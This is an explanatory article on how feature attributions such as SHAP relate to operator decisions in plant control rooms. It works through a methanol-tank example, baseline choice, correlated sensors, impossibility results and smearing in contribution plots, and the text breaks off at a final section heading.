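# From feature attributions to operator decisions in safety-critical control

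## What operators decide and what a feature attribution tells them

Chemical plants, nuclear reactors and ships run under automatic control most of the time. In a modern chemical plant, the automation is a distributed control system, a network of computers that reads the sensors, moves the valves and pumps, and holds each measured quantity near its set point, or target value. An operator in a control room or on a ship's bridge supervises the automation by watching the displays, and steps in when it can no longer maintain control. Engineers call this an upset or an abnormal situation. Bullemer and Reising (2015), in *Managing Human Reliability*, describe it as a disturbance that the control system cannot correct, so people have to bring the process back under control before the disturbance grows into an accident.

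Developers now add machine-learning models to such plants and vessels. A model takes sensor readings as inputs and calculates an output, such as the probability that a pump will fail within the hour. The calculation inside a large model is too long for anyone to follow, so developers often attach an explanation to the output. This is frequently a feature attribution, a set of numbers that divides the output among the inputs according to how much each input moved the output from a reference value. Numbers calculated with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, are called SHAP values. A recommendation, by contrast, is a statement of what the operator should do now. A decision support system is software that offers diagnoses, forecasts or recommendations and leaves the action to the operator.

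### A tank of methanol

The methanol supply in a simulated factory illustrates the difference. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built a decision support system for this factory, which makes 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour by reacting methanol with air. A pump draws liquid methanol from a storage tank and sends it through a heater, which turns it into gas before it reaches the reactor. A pipe feeds nitrogen into the gas-filled space above the liquid in the tank.

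As the pump draws the liquid down, the gas has more room and its pressure falls unless enough nitrogen comes in to compensate. Low nitrogen flow or strong pumping therefore lowers the pressure, and more nitrogen than is needed to compensate raises it. In normal running, an automatic controller admits about 4 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. Mietkiewicz and colleagues give an example of a safe range that is narrow, 101,200 to 102,600 pascals, and close to the pressure of the outside air. The outside air can crush the tank if the pressure inside falls far enough below this range, and the tank can burst if the pressure rises far enough above it.

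### An upset from the alarm to the check

Descriptions of what operators do in an upset agree fairly well across industries. NUREG-2114, a review of psychological research on reactor crews by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), divides their work into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork. IDHEAS-ECA, a later NRC method for estimating human error, applies almost the same division to any human task. For refineries and chemical plants, Bullemer and Laberge (2010), in *Abnormal Situation Management and the Human Side of Process Safety*, describe a loop of orienting, evaluating, acting and assessing. In short, the operator has to notice a problem, diagnose it, choose a response, carry it out and check the result.

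Noticing a fault is often hard because one fault can set off many alarms. JPT, a petroleum industry journal, described a test with alarm floods that researchers built from a site's own records. The scenarios produced 85 to 316 alarms in ten minutes, or one every two to seven seconds, though only 13 to 28 of them were distinct.

The operator diagnoses a problem by fitting the readings into an explanation of what is wrong. The NRC report uses psychologist Gary Klein's theory of this process, in which the readings suggest a provisional explanation and the explanation guides which readings people look at next. Neither comes first, and people go back and forth until the explanation satisfies them. Falling pressure in the methanol tank might mean a failed controller, a blocked supply or just a bad sensor. Plant staff in Bullemer and Reising's account named instrument failure as a leading source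 of upsets and found it hard to distinguish from a real process disturbance.

Operators then choose what to do. In a nuclear plant, procedures dictate much of this choice, but operators keep their own idea of what they must achieve and look to the procedure to confirm it. When no procedure fits, they rely on their expertise alone. Mietkiewicz and colleagues stress how much an operator must keep in mind at this point: many readings, outside conditions such as the weather, and the likely outcome of each possible action.

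The action itself can go wrong, even when it is only changing a set point or turning a valve. The NRC report distinguishes slips, in which a person does something other than what they planned, from lapses, in which they forget a step or take it at the wrong time. It also counts verifying the outcome as part of the action. When to verify depends on the process. Some upsets require a response within moments, while others, according to Bullemer and Reising, require a disciplined pace, so that each change can take effect throughout the plant before the operator makes the next. Operators also go back and forth among the steps, and in a crew several people do so at once.

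Things can go wrong at any of these points. In 1993 and 1994 a team under Bullemer spent five days at each of five plants in North America and Europe and asked staff why manual interventions sometimes made things worse. Staff cited misjudging the situation, responding slowly, choosing the wrong intervention and giving the wrong command. Bullemer and Laberge later listed 40 failures in carrying out procedures during upsets, including 15 inappropriate actions, 12 failures to detect an abnormal condition, and 8 failures that came from not understanding the impact. The interviews are old and the count is small, but both suggest that a tool that helps only with diagnosis leaves much of the danger in place.

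Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use four terms for what such tools can improve or worsen. *Situation awareness* is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. *Workload* is the mental effort a task demands relative to the operator's capacity. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it against other evidence. *Transparency* is the display of what an automated system has detected, what it has inferred and what it is set to do. A tool can improve one of these and worsen another. Mietkiewicz and colleagues, for example, saw signs that their system reduced workload but also somewhat reduced situation awareness.

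### The questions an operator has to answer

The steps raise a handful of questions, and different kinds of information answer them.

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| What is happening? | Reliable readings and the name of the fault |
| Why is it happening? | The cause in the plant, such as a broken part or a wrong setting |
| How long is there? | A forecast of when the process will leave its safe range |
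| What can I do? | The actions that equipment, procedures and the operator's authority allow |
| What will it lead to? | A forecast for each action, including doing nothing |
| How sure is this? | A probability or range, and a check on the sensors behind it |
| **Why did the model give this output?** | **A feature attribution** |

Only the question in bold is about the model; the others are about the plant or how far to trust what is known about it. It is easy to confuse a reason for the model's output with a cause of the upset, because both answer a "why" question.

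Suppose a model predicts an 85% chance of a low-pressure alarm in the methanol tank, and a 5% chance for the baseline, a reference input that here stands for normal running. An attribution might divide the 80-point difference into 50 for nitrogen flow, 20 for pump power and 10 for liquid level. This directs the operator to the nitrogen line, and an operator who knows that the flow meter has been unreliable all week has good reason to doubt the forecast. But nitrogen flow would get the same 50 points whether a valve had stuck, the supply had run out or the meter had failed. The points also don't show how many minutes remain, or whether to restore the nitrogen or slow the pump. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a display for the same simulated plant that instead gives, before the alarm sounds, the root cause of the predicted failure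 and a short version of the procedure to follow.

A correct diagnosis does not determine the right action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give in industrial plants, uses the example of a reactor that has lost its cooling. A system may name the fault correctly and still recommend a step that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow measurement, exceeds the system's delegated authority, or comes too late. Conversely, a system with an incomplete diagnosis and doubtful readings can still give the right advice, which may be to hold, verify or call someone with more authority. The framework therefore assesses the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, and rejects any action that fails on evidence, authority or physical consequences, however well it does on other criteria. It covers only two plant profiles so far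 and does not estimate how often real advice fails in these ways. The distinction between diagnosis and action still holds, and a feature attribution is one step further from the action, since at best it shows what a model based its diagnosis on.

### What "explanation" means for different models

How far an attribution is from the operator's decision depends on what the model outputs. Some models predict or detect, some recommend settings, and some control the plant directly.

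A model that predicts or detects outputs a probability, a category or an alarm. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that used SHAP to explain predictions of accidents at sea, the classification of ships by type and the detention of ships in port. It also cites work on bearings in which SHAP values ranked the skewness and shape factor of the vibration signal as most important for recognising defects. An engineer can use that result to decide which data to collect, but an officer with a failing bearing cannot use it to decide whether to slow the engine. The model's output does not include an action, so explaining the output cannot justify one. The paper proposes a conceptual design that adds this missing step as a separate decision-making component with its own expert knowledge. In this design, one component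 flags an abnormal cylinder temperature, another forecasts a further rise, and the decision component turns the two into an instruction to inspect the engine.

When a model recommends settings, such as a pump speed, its output is already advice. An attribution divides the recommended value among the measurements that led to it, which explains why the model recommended that setting. This is closer to what an operator needs, but it does not show what would happen if the operator refused the advice. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports that experts reading such explanations consistently skipped the detailed breakdown and looked for the recommendation. The developers removed raw SHAP values, which did not help readers new to the method, and put a one-sentence summary of the action first.

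*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) studies a controller that runs an industrial compressed air system directly, without an operator to carry out its output. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial which actions earn the highest reward. The paper applies SHAP at three levels. Averages over many cases identify the inputs that matter overall, such as pressure. Plots of each input's contribution against its value help engineers judge whether the controller has learned something physically plausible. Breakdowns of single decisions help with debugging and checking unusual cases. These analyses are mainly useful to the people who build or approve the controller. The operator on shift has to decide whether to leave it in charge, and an attribution is weak evidence for that decision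 because a controller can respond to the right measurement and still put the plant in an unsafe state ten minutes later.

Models of the same type can have different amounts of authority. Misra and colleagues distinguish an advisory role, a supervised role in which a person approves each corrective action, and an autonomous role within set limits. A recommendation that is acceptable in one role may be unacceptable in another.

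### How current research describes the gap

In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, a survey of research on factories that adapt to their workers, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) write that methods such as SHAP give results that data scientists can interpret but that are "rarely actionable for factory floor operators". Their example is a system that predicts fatigue from wearable sensors. SHAP identified chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors, and a dashboard showed a running fatigue score, but nothing turned either into an instruction for the workstation. They suggest that a worker could use advice to lower the bench by a stated amount. Pereira and colleagues support their general claim with a single citation and do not measure it, and assembly work differs from control-room work, so the claim is best read as an informed judgement.

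*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on explanations has produced methods faster than reasons to use them. It surveyed 34 people with direct experience of explanation methods, and reports that 38.2% could not integrate explanations into their workflows and 44.1% struggled to communicate them to decision-makers. The answers that respondents ticked were milder. Thirteen said that they had "encountered challenges" with integration, which is not the same as failing at it, and fifteen had found the results challenging to understand or to explain to end users. The respondents were users and students of explanation methods, 24 of them in academia and only six in industry, and the survey did not set out to sample plant operators. Twenty-six respondents said that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly.

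So the percentages are weak evidence about control rooms. They do show that people who know these methods well have trouble explaining the results to others, and an operator in the middle of an upset has less time and usually less training in statistics. Moshkovitz and colleagues also found little testing of whether explanations help. Only four of the 34 had tested theirs in a study with users. The group also had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences, and about 11% of them reported a user study.

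## Calculating and reading a feature attribution

The points in an attribution depend on the model, the sensor readings, the baseline, the method the developer chose, and how that method handles sensors whose readings move together. A small invented example shows these effects.

### The Shapley formula

Suppose a model calculates a risk score for the methanol tank with this formula:

10 + 40L + 20H + 20LH

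L is 1 when nitrogen flow is low, H is 1 when pump power is high, and both are 0 in normal running, which is the baseline. The score is therefore 10 in normal running, 50 with low flow alone, 30 with high pump power alone, and 90 with both. An attribution has to divide the 80-point increase from 10 to 90 between flow and pump power. Low flow alone adds 40 points and high pump power alone adds 20, so those 60 are easy to assign. The other 20 are an interaction that appears only when both conditions hold.

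The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule behind SHAP values in 1953. Applied to a model, the rule switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their current ones and records how much the output changes at each step. The change for each input can depend on the order, so the rule averages it over all orders.

| Order | Flow adds | Pump adds |
|---|---|---|
| Flow first, then pump | 40 | 40 |
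| Pump first, then flow | 60 | 20 |
| **Average** | **50** | **30** |

In general, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is its size. The sum runs over all such sets, including the empty set. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their current values and the rest have their baseline values, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding i to S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of the n! possible orders of the inputs in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i. With two inputs, each weight is ½, so the attribution for flow is ½(50 − 10) + ½(90 − 30) = 50.

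Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, in 2017. Part of its appeal is that the Shapley value is the only rule that has all four properties listed in *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025). The points add up to the whole difference. Two inputs that always contribute equally get equal points. An input that never changes the output gets none. If a model's output is the sum of two smaller models' outputs, each input's points are the sum of its points in the two smaller models.

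The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so 20 inputs need over a million runs of the model. To avoid this, TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly, while KernelSHAP, which works with any model, estimates the values from a sample of the sets.

Restoring the nitrogen flow while the pump is still running hard would lower the score by 60 points, from 90 to 30, rather than by the 50 points attributed to flow. Slowing the pump instead would lower it by 40. Either change removes the whole interaction between the two inputs, whereas the attribution gives half of it to each.

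### The choice of baseline

Now suppose the pump has been running hard all day to meet an order, and nitrogen flow has just dropped. If the baseline is the plant's state this morning, the pump gets no points, because its reading has not changed since then. Another option is to average over past records. The last row of the table shows the result if, in those records, flow was always normal and the pump ran hard half the time.

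| Baseline | Score at baseline | Flow | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| This morning | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Average of past records | 20 | 55 | 15 |

All three rows are correct. They explain why the score is higher than in normal running, this morning, and on average, respectively. An operator who has known about the pump all day probably wants the comparison with this morning. The display needs to name the baseline for the operator to know which comparison it shows.

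SHAP software typically averages over a sample of records called a background dataset, which developers choose in different ways. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* used 1,024 randomly sampled states for its compressed-air controller. For a detector of cyberattacks on a water treatment plant, Franco de la Peña and colleagues used 500 records, 12.1% of them from attacks. Their attributions therefore compare each case with a mixture of normal operation and operation under attack.

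### Correlated and duplicated sensors

Plants often measure the same thing twice. Suppose engineers add a second flow sensor, D, to the nitrogen line and retrain the model, which now uses the average of L and D wherever it used L before. When both sensors show low flow, the score is still 90, but L and D now split the 50 points for flow and get 25 each. The pump, with 30 points, now ranks first, although the process itself has not changed.

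Training could also produce a model that uses L and ignores D, with 50 points for L, none for D and 30 for the pump. Both models give the same score whenever the sensors agree, so the engineers can't use accuracy to choose between them, and which one training produces can depend on chance.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no way of ranking inputs avoids this problem. If two inputs are interchangeable, there are equally good models that rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one training run to the next, and a ranking that never changes must either be wrong about some models or leave the two inputs tied. In their theory of boosted trees, which are models that add up many small decision trees, one of two correlated inputs can receive up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much attribution as the other,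 where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about five times as much. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

Their remedy is to train at least 25 models from different random starting points and average the SHAP values. This cuts reversals to below 1% and gives interchangeable inputs tied ranks. It would not help with the tank, however, because averaging a model that uses only L with one that uses only D again gives 25 each for L and D and 30 for the pump, so the pump still ranks first. Treating L and D as a single input in the Shapley formula does help, because it restores the values of 50 for flow and 30 for the pump.

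Duplicated sensors raise another difficulty. To find the points for L alone, the calculation has to run the model with L low and D normal, which two healthy sensors on one pipe would never show. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, define the two main ways of filling in the inputs outside S:

- **Interventional SHAP** breaks the correlation. It draws the missing inputs from the background data without regard to the known ones, so v(S) is the average of f(x_S, X_rest), where f is the model, x_S the known values and X_rest the random ones.
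- **Observational SHAP** keeps the correlation. It draws only values that occur together with the known ones, so v(S) is the average of f(X) given that X_S = x_S.

The results differ most for the model that ignores D. Interventional SHAP gives D no points. Observational SHAP gives about 23 points each to L and D and 33 to the pump, if low flow and high pump power are rare and unrelated in the background data. D gets points because a low reading on D implies one on L. Interventional values thus show which inputs the model uses, while observational values show which inputs carry information about its output. Someone debugging the model will usually want interventional values, which are also more common in practice because they are easier to calculate.

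The weakness of interventional SHAP values is that they depend on what the model does with impossible combinations of readings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a model that plainly uses an input even though that input's interventional SHAP value is zero in every case that can occur. They chose the model's outputs for impossible combinations so that the contributions cancel. Engineers who drop sensors with small average SHAP values could therefore drop one that the model uses. They can avoid this by shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the values, so that the average covers the impossible combinations too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that an input with a small average on the shuffled data has little effect on the predictions, and that engineers can safely discard it.

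### Windows of sensor data

Many plant models use a stretch of recent history instead of a single instant, which multiplies the inputs. The attack detector that Franco de la Peña and colleagues studied takes ten seconds of data at a time, with 69 values for each second, so it has 690 inputs. Nobody can use a list of 690 attributions during an alarm, so the usual solution is to calculate them all and then add up the points for each sensor.

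Franco de la Peña and colleagues instead form the groups first and treat each group as a single input in the Shapley formula. A group can be everything measured in one second, all ten seconds from one sensor or actuator, or all the devices in one stage of the process. When inputs within a group interact, this gives a different answer from calculating separate attributions and adding them up. Suppose the tank model counted flow as low only when both L and D read low. Each of the three inputs would then have a separate attribution of 26.7, so the two flow sensors would add up to 53.3. Grouping the two sensors first would give 50.

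The difference was much larger in the water plant, a small but fully working test facility. The detector caught 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. Grouping first ranked the attacked device at the top in 14 of those 21, compared with 6 for ordinary SHAP with the points added up afterwards. It ranked the attacked stage of the process at the top in 19, compared with 8 for ordinary SHAP. In one attack on a chemical sensor, grouping first gave that sensor 91.7% of the attribution, while ordinary SHAP gave it 17.8%. Some of this gap may come from sampling, since the grouped method used up to 880 sets of inputs for each of its 44 devices, while KernelSHAP used 3,428 sets for all 690 inputs together. Grouping first also kept the running time nearly constant as the window grew from two seconds to sixty, because the number of devices to score stayed at 44.

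Grouping by second shows when the evidence appeared. At the start of an attack, the latest seconds in the window contributed most, and as the attack ended, the contribution moved to the earliest ones. To show changes over time, the compressed-air developers instead recalculated SHAP values at every step while varying demand and holding pressure constant. Forecast demand contributed most while demand rose, and its contribution was negative while demand was low.

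### Why methods disagree

SHAP is one of many attribution methods. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, generates inputs close to the current one, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs. The formula's coefficients are the attribution. If L and H can take any value around 1, LIME gives flow about 60 and the pump about 40. These are the slopes of the score at the current point, and they add up to 100 instead of 80 because LIME does not compare the current point with a baseline. Another method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the current point. For the tank it gives 50 and 30, the same as SHAP.

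Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, explain why attribution methods sometimes agree. They consider any method that meets three conditions: the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, unused inputs get zero, and the attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of the attributions for each model. If the model is nearly linear, every such method gives each input roughly its slope times its distance from the baseline. The possible error in this approximation grows with the model's curvature, so two such methods can differ widely only when the model curves or its inputs interact.

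Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider these requirements too restrictive and keep only the last one. In the simplest version of their alternative, an input's attribution is the average output when that input keeps its current value and the others vary over their whole range. For the tank, this gives 70 for flow and 60 for the pump. Three reasonable methods therefore give 50, 60 and 70 for flow, and 30, 40 and 60 for the pump, with the same model and readings.

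Flow ranks first in all of these, but rankings can also differ. In one version of the compressed-air controller, with three compressors and a three-step demand forecast, SHAP ranked the current level of one compressor above the first forecast value, while an analysis of slopes ranked the forecast above all the compressor levels. The two methods agreed on most other rankings, and both put pressure first.

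Users have little to guide their choice of method. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 24 of the 34 respondents used feature attribution, and they named 16 techniques. Eighteen respondents chose their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only ten because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

### What an attribution cannot guarantee

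Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many models, a large positive attribution does not reliably indicate that lowering the input would lower the output.

Suppose a model's risk score depends only on nitrogen flow, and is 10 at L = 0 and 90 at L = 1. With normal running as the baseline, the attribution to flow at L = 1 must be 80 points, whether the score rises steadily or peaks at 95 when L is 0.9 and then falls to 90. In the second case, restoring a little nitrogen would at first raise the score.

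The general result has three conditions. First, the method must be complete and linear. A method is complete if the points add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, the points for an input depend only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near the current input and quite differently elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Third, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user cares about. When the baseline is the training data, a single record outside that range is enough.

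Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the current input and any attribution value, there is a model with both. A rule that uses only the attribution therefore cannot distinguish a model whose output rises with the input from one whose output falls. In the worst case, its false alarm rate is at least as high as its correct detection rate, which is no better than guessing. The same applies to detecting whether the output depends on an input at all.

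This result does not apply to linear models, and the slope still describes the effect of very small changes. The result is also only about guarantees and does not show that attributions usually mislead, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For one family of simple curves, they proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all inputs at zero than with all inputs at their minimum. The tabular datasets covered subjects such as wine, credit and chess, so the results may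 not carry over to plant data, where a well-designed model may be smoother.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other inputs, beyond what the prediction alone implies. By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative when the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of some unknown depth. A deep enough tree can give each data point its own tiny region, so it can match any finite set of predictions without changing the SHAP values. Seeing more explanations does not help. SHAP values become informative once the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, so a developer who supplies them should also say how complex the model can be. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as a minimum requirement, and an explanation that meets it may still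 be of no use.

Simple models can have the same problem. Günther and colleagues show that when two inputs are always equal, as with duplicate sensors, SHAP can be uninformative even for simple step-shaped functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs fail for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and that attributions to groups can succeed.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly summarise it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

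### Querying the model directly

To find out how the output would change, a user can change the input and run the model again. For the tank, setting flow back to normal gives a score of 30, and setting the pump back to normal gives 50. The attribution of 50 and 30 did not determine these scores. If there are duplicate flow sensors, the user has to change both readings together.

Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs are enough to detect whether a model responds to an input. If the runs use random values of the input, the chance of detecting a response after n runs is

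1 − (1 − 2e/(Kd))ⁿ

where e is the smallest change in output that matters, d is the range over which the input varies, and K is the fastest rate at which the output can change. For a 1% change in output, a 5% range and a K of 1, five runs give a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply when several inputs can change at once. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. That is often affordable when engineers test a model before installing it, but may be too slow during an alarm.

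The compressed-air developers used the same approach on a smaller scale. They held the pressure at five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to far more than one compressor could supply. The controller's output rose smoothly with demand when there was one compressor, and in steps when there were three, as more of them switched on. Engineers can compare such curves with how they would run the compressors themselves.

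Even so, these are facts about the model. Changing a number in its input differs from turning a valve, which may also change other readings. A model may also respond badly to combinations of readings absent from its training data.

### Finding errors in a model

Despite these limits, an exactly calculated SHAP value is correct for one model and one baseline. When the pump ranks above two flow sensors, neither sensor alone contributes more to that model's score than the pump does. Engineers can treat this result as a clue and test it before relying on it. Günther and colleagues accept this use in debugging, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. Debugging is also a common goal in practice, given by 18 of the 34 respondents to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues.

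The compressed-air study includes such a check. In the finished controller, low pressure pushed compressor output up and high pressure pushed it down, as an engineer would expect. In a controller the developers examined after only five rounds of training, the level of one compressor ranked above both pressure and forecast demand. That ranking would be a good reason not to put a controller into service. But the developers already knew this controller was barely trained, so the comparison only illustrates how SHAP could expose an error. In a finished controller, a fixed-speed compressor being switched off tended to reduce the recommended output, and the developers could explain this only tentatively.

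*Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jutte and Odyurt, 2026) gives a stronger example. Its model used the electric current drawn by a small computer to tell whether the computer was running normally, had a broken fan or had too little voltage. It classified windows of 100 measurements with 83.78% accuracy. Jutte and Odyurt split the signal into five parts that an engineer would recognise, such as its average level, its peaks and its rapid fluctuations, and calculated a SHAP value for each. The model relied mostly on the average level, and many of its errors occurred where normal running and a broken fan produced similar levels. They suspected that the window was too short to show how the level changed over time. Accuracy rose to 87.9% with windows of 200 measurements and 92.3% with windows of 400.

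Trying different window lengths might have led to the same improvement, and Jutte and Odyurt did not compare the two approaches. Their test rig was also much simpler than a plant. But SHAP led them to a specific suspicion about the model, which they had time to test by retraining it.

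## Tracing the influential sensors to a fault

Since the early 1990s, long before SHAP, process engineers have ranked sensors by how much each contributes to an alarm. Such a ranking can point to the wrong part of a plant because the calculation can spread one sensor's error over healthy sensors, and because the effects of a fault can travel through the plant, far from its cause.

### Contribution plots

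The rankings come from principal component analysis, which summarises how a plant's sensors normally move together. Engineers take records of normal operation, subtract each sensor's average and put the readings on a common scale. They then calculate a few patterns, the principal components, that account for most of the variation. Each sensor has a weight in each component, called its loading.

For each new set of readings, the software multiplies every reading by its loading and adds the products to get the score, which measures the strength of the pattern at that moment. Multiplying the score by each sensor's loading gives the reading that the pattern predicts for that sensor. The residual is the actual reading minus the predicted one, and the squared prediction error (SPE) is the sum of the squared residuals. A high SPE means the sensors have stopped moving together in the usual way, so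 the software raises an alarm when the SPE passes a limit that normal operation rarely exceeds.

A contribution plot is a bar chart of the squared residuals, with one bar for each sensor. Engineers start their search at the tallest bar. According to *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013), the method became so popular because it is easy to set up and needs no records of past faults, which are scarce since plants run normally most of the time.

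### How a healthy sensor gets the blame

Suppose a model has two sensors and one component, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6. Sensor 1 develops a fault and reads 5 too high, while sensor 2 correctly stays at its average. The score is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.

| | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 (healthy) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, relative to average | 5 | 0 |
| Predicted reading | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Residual | 1.8 | −2.4 |
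| **Contribution to the SPE** | **3.24** | **5.76** |

The healthy sensor, sensor 2, has the larger contribution. The false reading raised the score, which raised the prediction for sensor 2 and made its actual reading look too low. Engineers call this effect smearing. A larger fault does not correct the ranking, because doubling the error multiplies both contributions by four.

Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, proposed a different calculation. It replaces each sensor's reading in turn with the value that minimizes the SPE, and records how far the SPE falls. With one component, this reconstruction-based contribution equals the squared residual divided by 1 minus the squared loading. For sensor 1 that is 3.24 / 0.36 = 9, and for sensor 2 it is 5.76 / 0.64 = 9.

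The result is a tie. Moving sensor 1 back to 0 would restore the normal pattern, but so would moving sensor 2 up to 3.75, and two sensors alone give no way to choose between these repairs. A third sensor can break the tie:

| | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Contribution to the SPE | 3.24 | 3.69 | 2.07 |
| **Reconstruction-based contribution** | **9** | **4.79** | **2.38** |

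The ordinary contributions still put a healthy sensor first, while the reconstruction-based ones now single out the faulty sensor.

Alcala and Qin prove that if one sensor is wrong and all the others are exactly at their averages, no healthy sensor can have a larger reconstruction-based contribution than the faulty one. They call this a guarantee of correct diagnosis, but a healthy sensor's contribution can equal the faulty one's. The proof also covers only a single faulty sensor, and strictly applies only when the fault is so large that normal variation in the other readings no longer matters.

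A simulation with six sensors and 2,000 random faults tested smaller faults. The SPE detected 78.4% of them. Among the detected faults, ordinary contributions identified the right sensor in 78.3% of cases and reconstruction-based ones in 90.9%. These rates rose to 95.3% and 97.9% with an index that combines the SPE with a measure of how far the plant has moved along its normal patterns, so the choice of alarm statistic mattered about as much as the choice of contribution.

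Van den Kerkhof and colleagues examined ordinary contributions, reconstruction-based contributions and a third type that multiplies each sensor's residual by its deviation from average. They found smearing in all three. The smearing depends on how many components the engineer keeps, and it tends to be worse between sensors that normally move together. None of the three methods guarantees a correct answer when two sensors are faulty at once. In simulations of such faults, ordinary contributions to the SPE identified the faulty sensors in at most 7% of cases. Reconstruction-based contributions, the best of the three for single faults, did worse than the third type.

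Ranking the sensors by their distance from average did better than any of the contributions when two sensors were faulty. Contributions did better only for small faults in a single sensor. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues therefore advise engineers to use the component model to detect a problem and then look at the raw deviations, unless the components have a clear physical meaning. Their simulation favours this advice, because all the faults were in sensors and the healthy readings stayed normal. When a pump or valve fails, many correct readings move away from average too.

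The Shapley formula also gives the third type of contribution for the SPE when the baseline is the average readings. In the two-sensor example, it gives 5 × 1.8 = 9 points to sensor 1 and 0 × (−2.4) = 0 to sensor 2, which is correct. SHAP therefore avoids the worst smearing when healthy sensors stay at the baseline, but it loses this protection when several readings move. *ABIGX* (Zhuo, Qian and colleagues, 2023) found a similar smearing effect in neural networks that classify faults. Its method, a relative of Integrated Gradients, uses a repaired version of the faulty readings as the baseline. The paper proves that the method reduces the effect, and that ordinary and reconstruction-based contributions are both special cases of it for linear models.

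### Controllers move the evidence

Even a perfect ranking of unusual readings can mislead in a plant under automatic control. If the methanol tank develops a small leak, the controller adds more nitrogen to hold the pressure at its set point, so the pressure reading stays normal while the nitrogen flow rises. An attribution will then point to the nitrogen line instead of the leaking tank.

If the leak appears suddenly and stays the same size, the operator sees the pressure dip and recover, but the valve stays further open than before. If the leak keeps growing, the valve keeps opening, and the pressure falls sharply only once the valve is fully open. Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2020) studied how sudden and gradual disturbances show up in a single control loop in *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control*. They suggest that separate charts for the quantity being held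 steady and the quantity the controller adjusts may make such disturbances easier to understand.

A controller that acts on a false reading can also cause a real upset. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) describes an attack on the Secure Water Treatment testbed, a working water plant that researchers use for security experiments. The attacker fixed a tank's level reading at a low value, and the tank overflowed because the control logic acted on that reading. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) uses a ventilation system as a test case. A temperature sensor in that system failed intermittently, and the visible symptom was an airflow well above its set point.

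Operators need to know whether a display shows a command or a measurement. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers describes an incident in which a batch reactor grew hotter while the signal to its cooling-water valve read "full open". Alarms for high temperature and low cooling flow followed, but the operator could not find the problem. The signal showed the controller's command. Valves can stick because of rust, dirt or material inside them, and the low flow was a reason to doubt that this one had opened.

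### How often the top-ranked sensor is the right one

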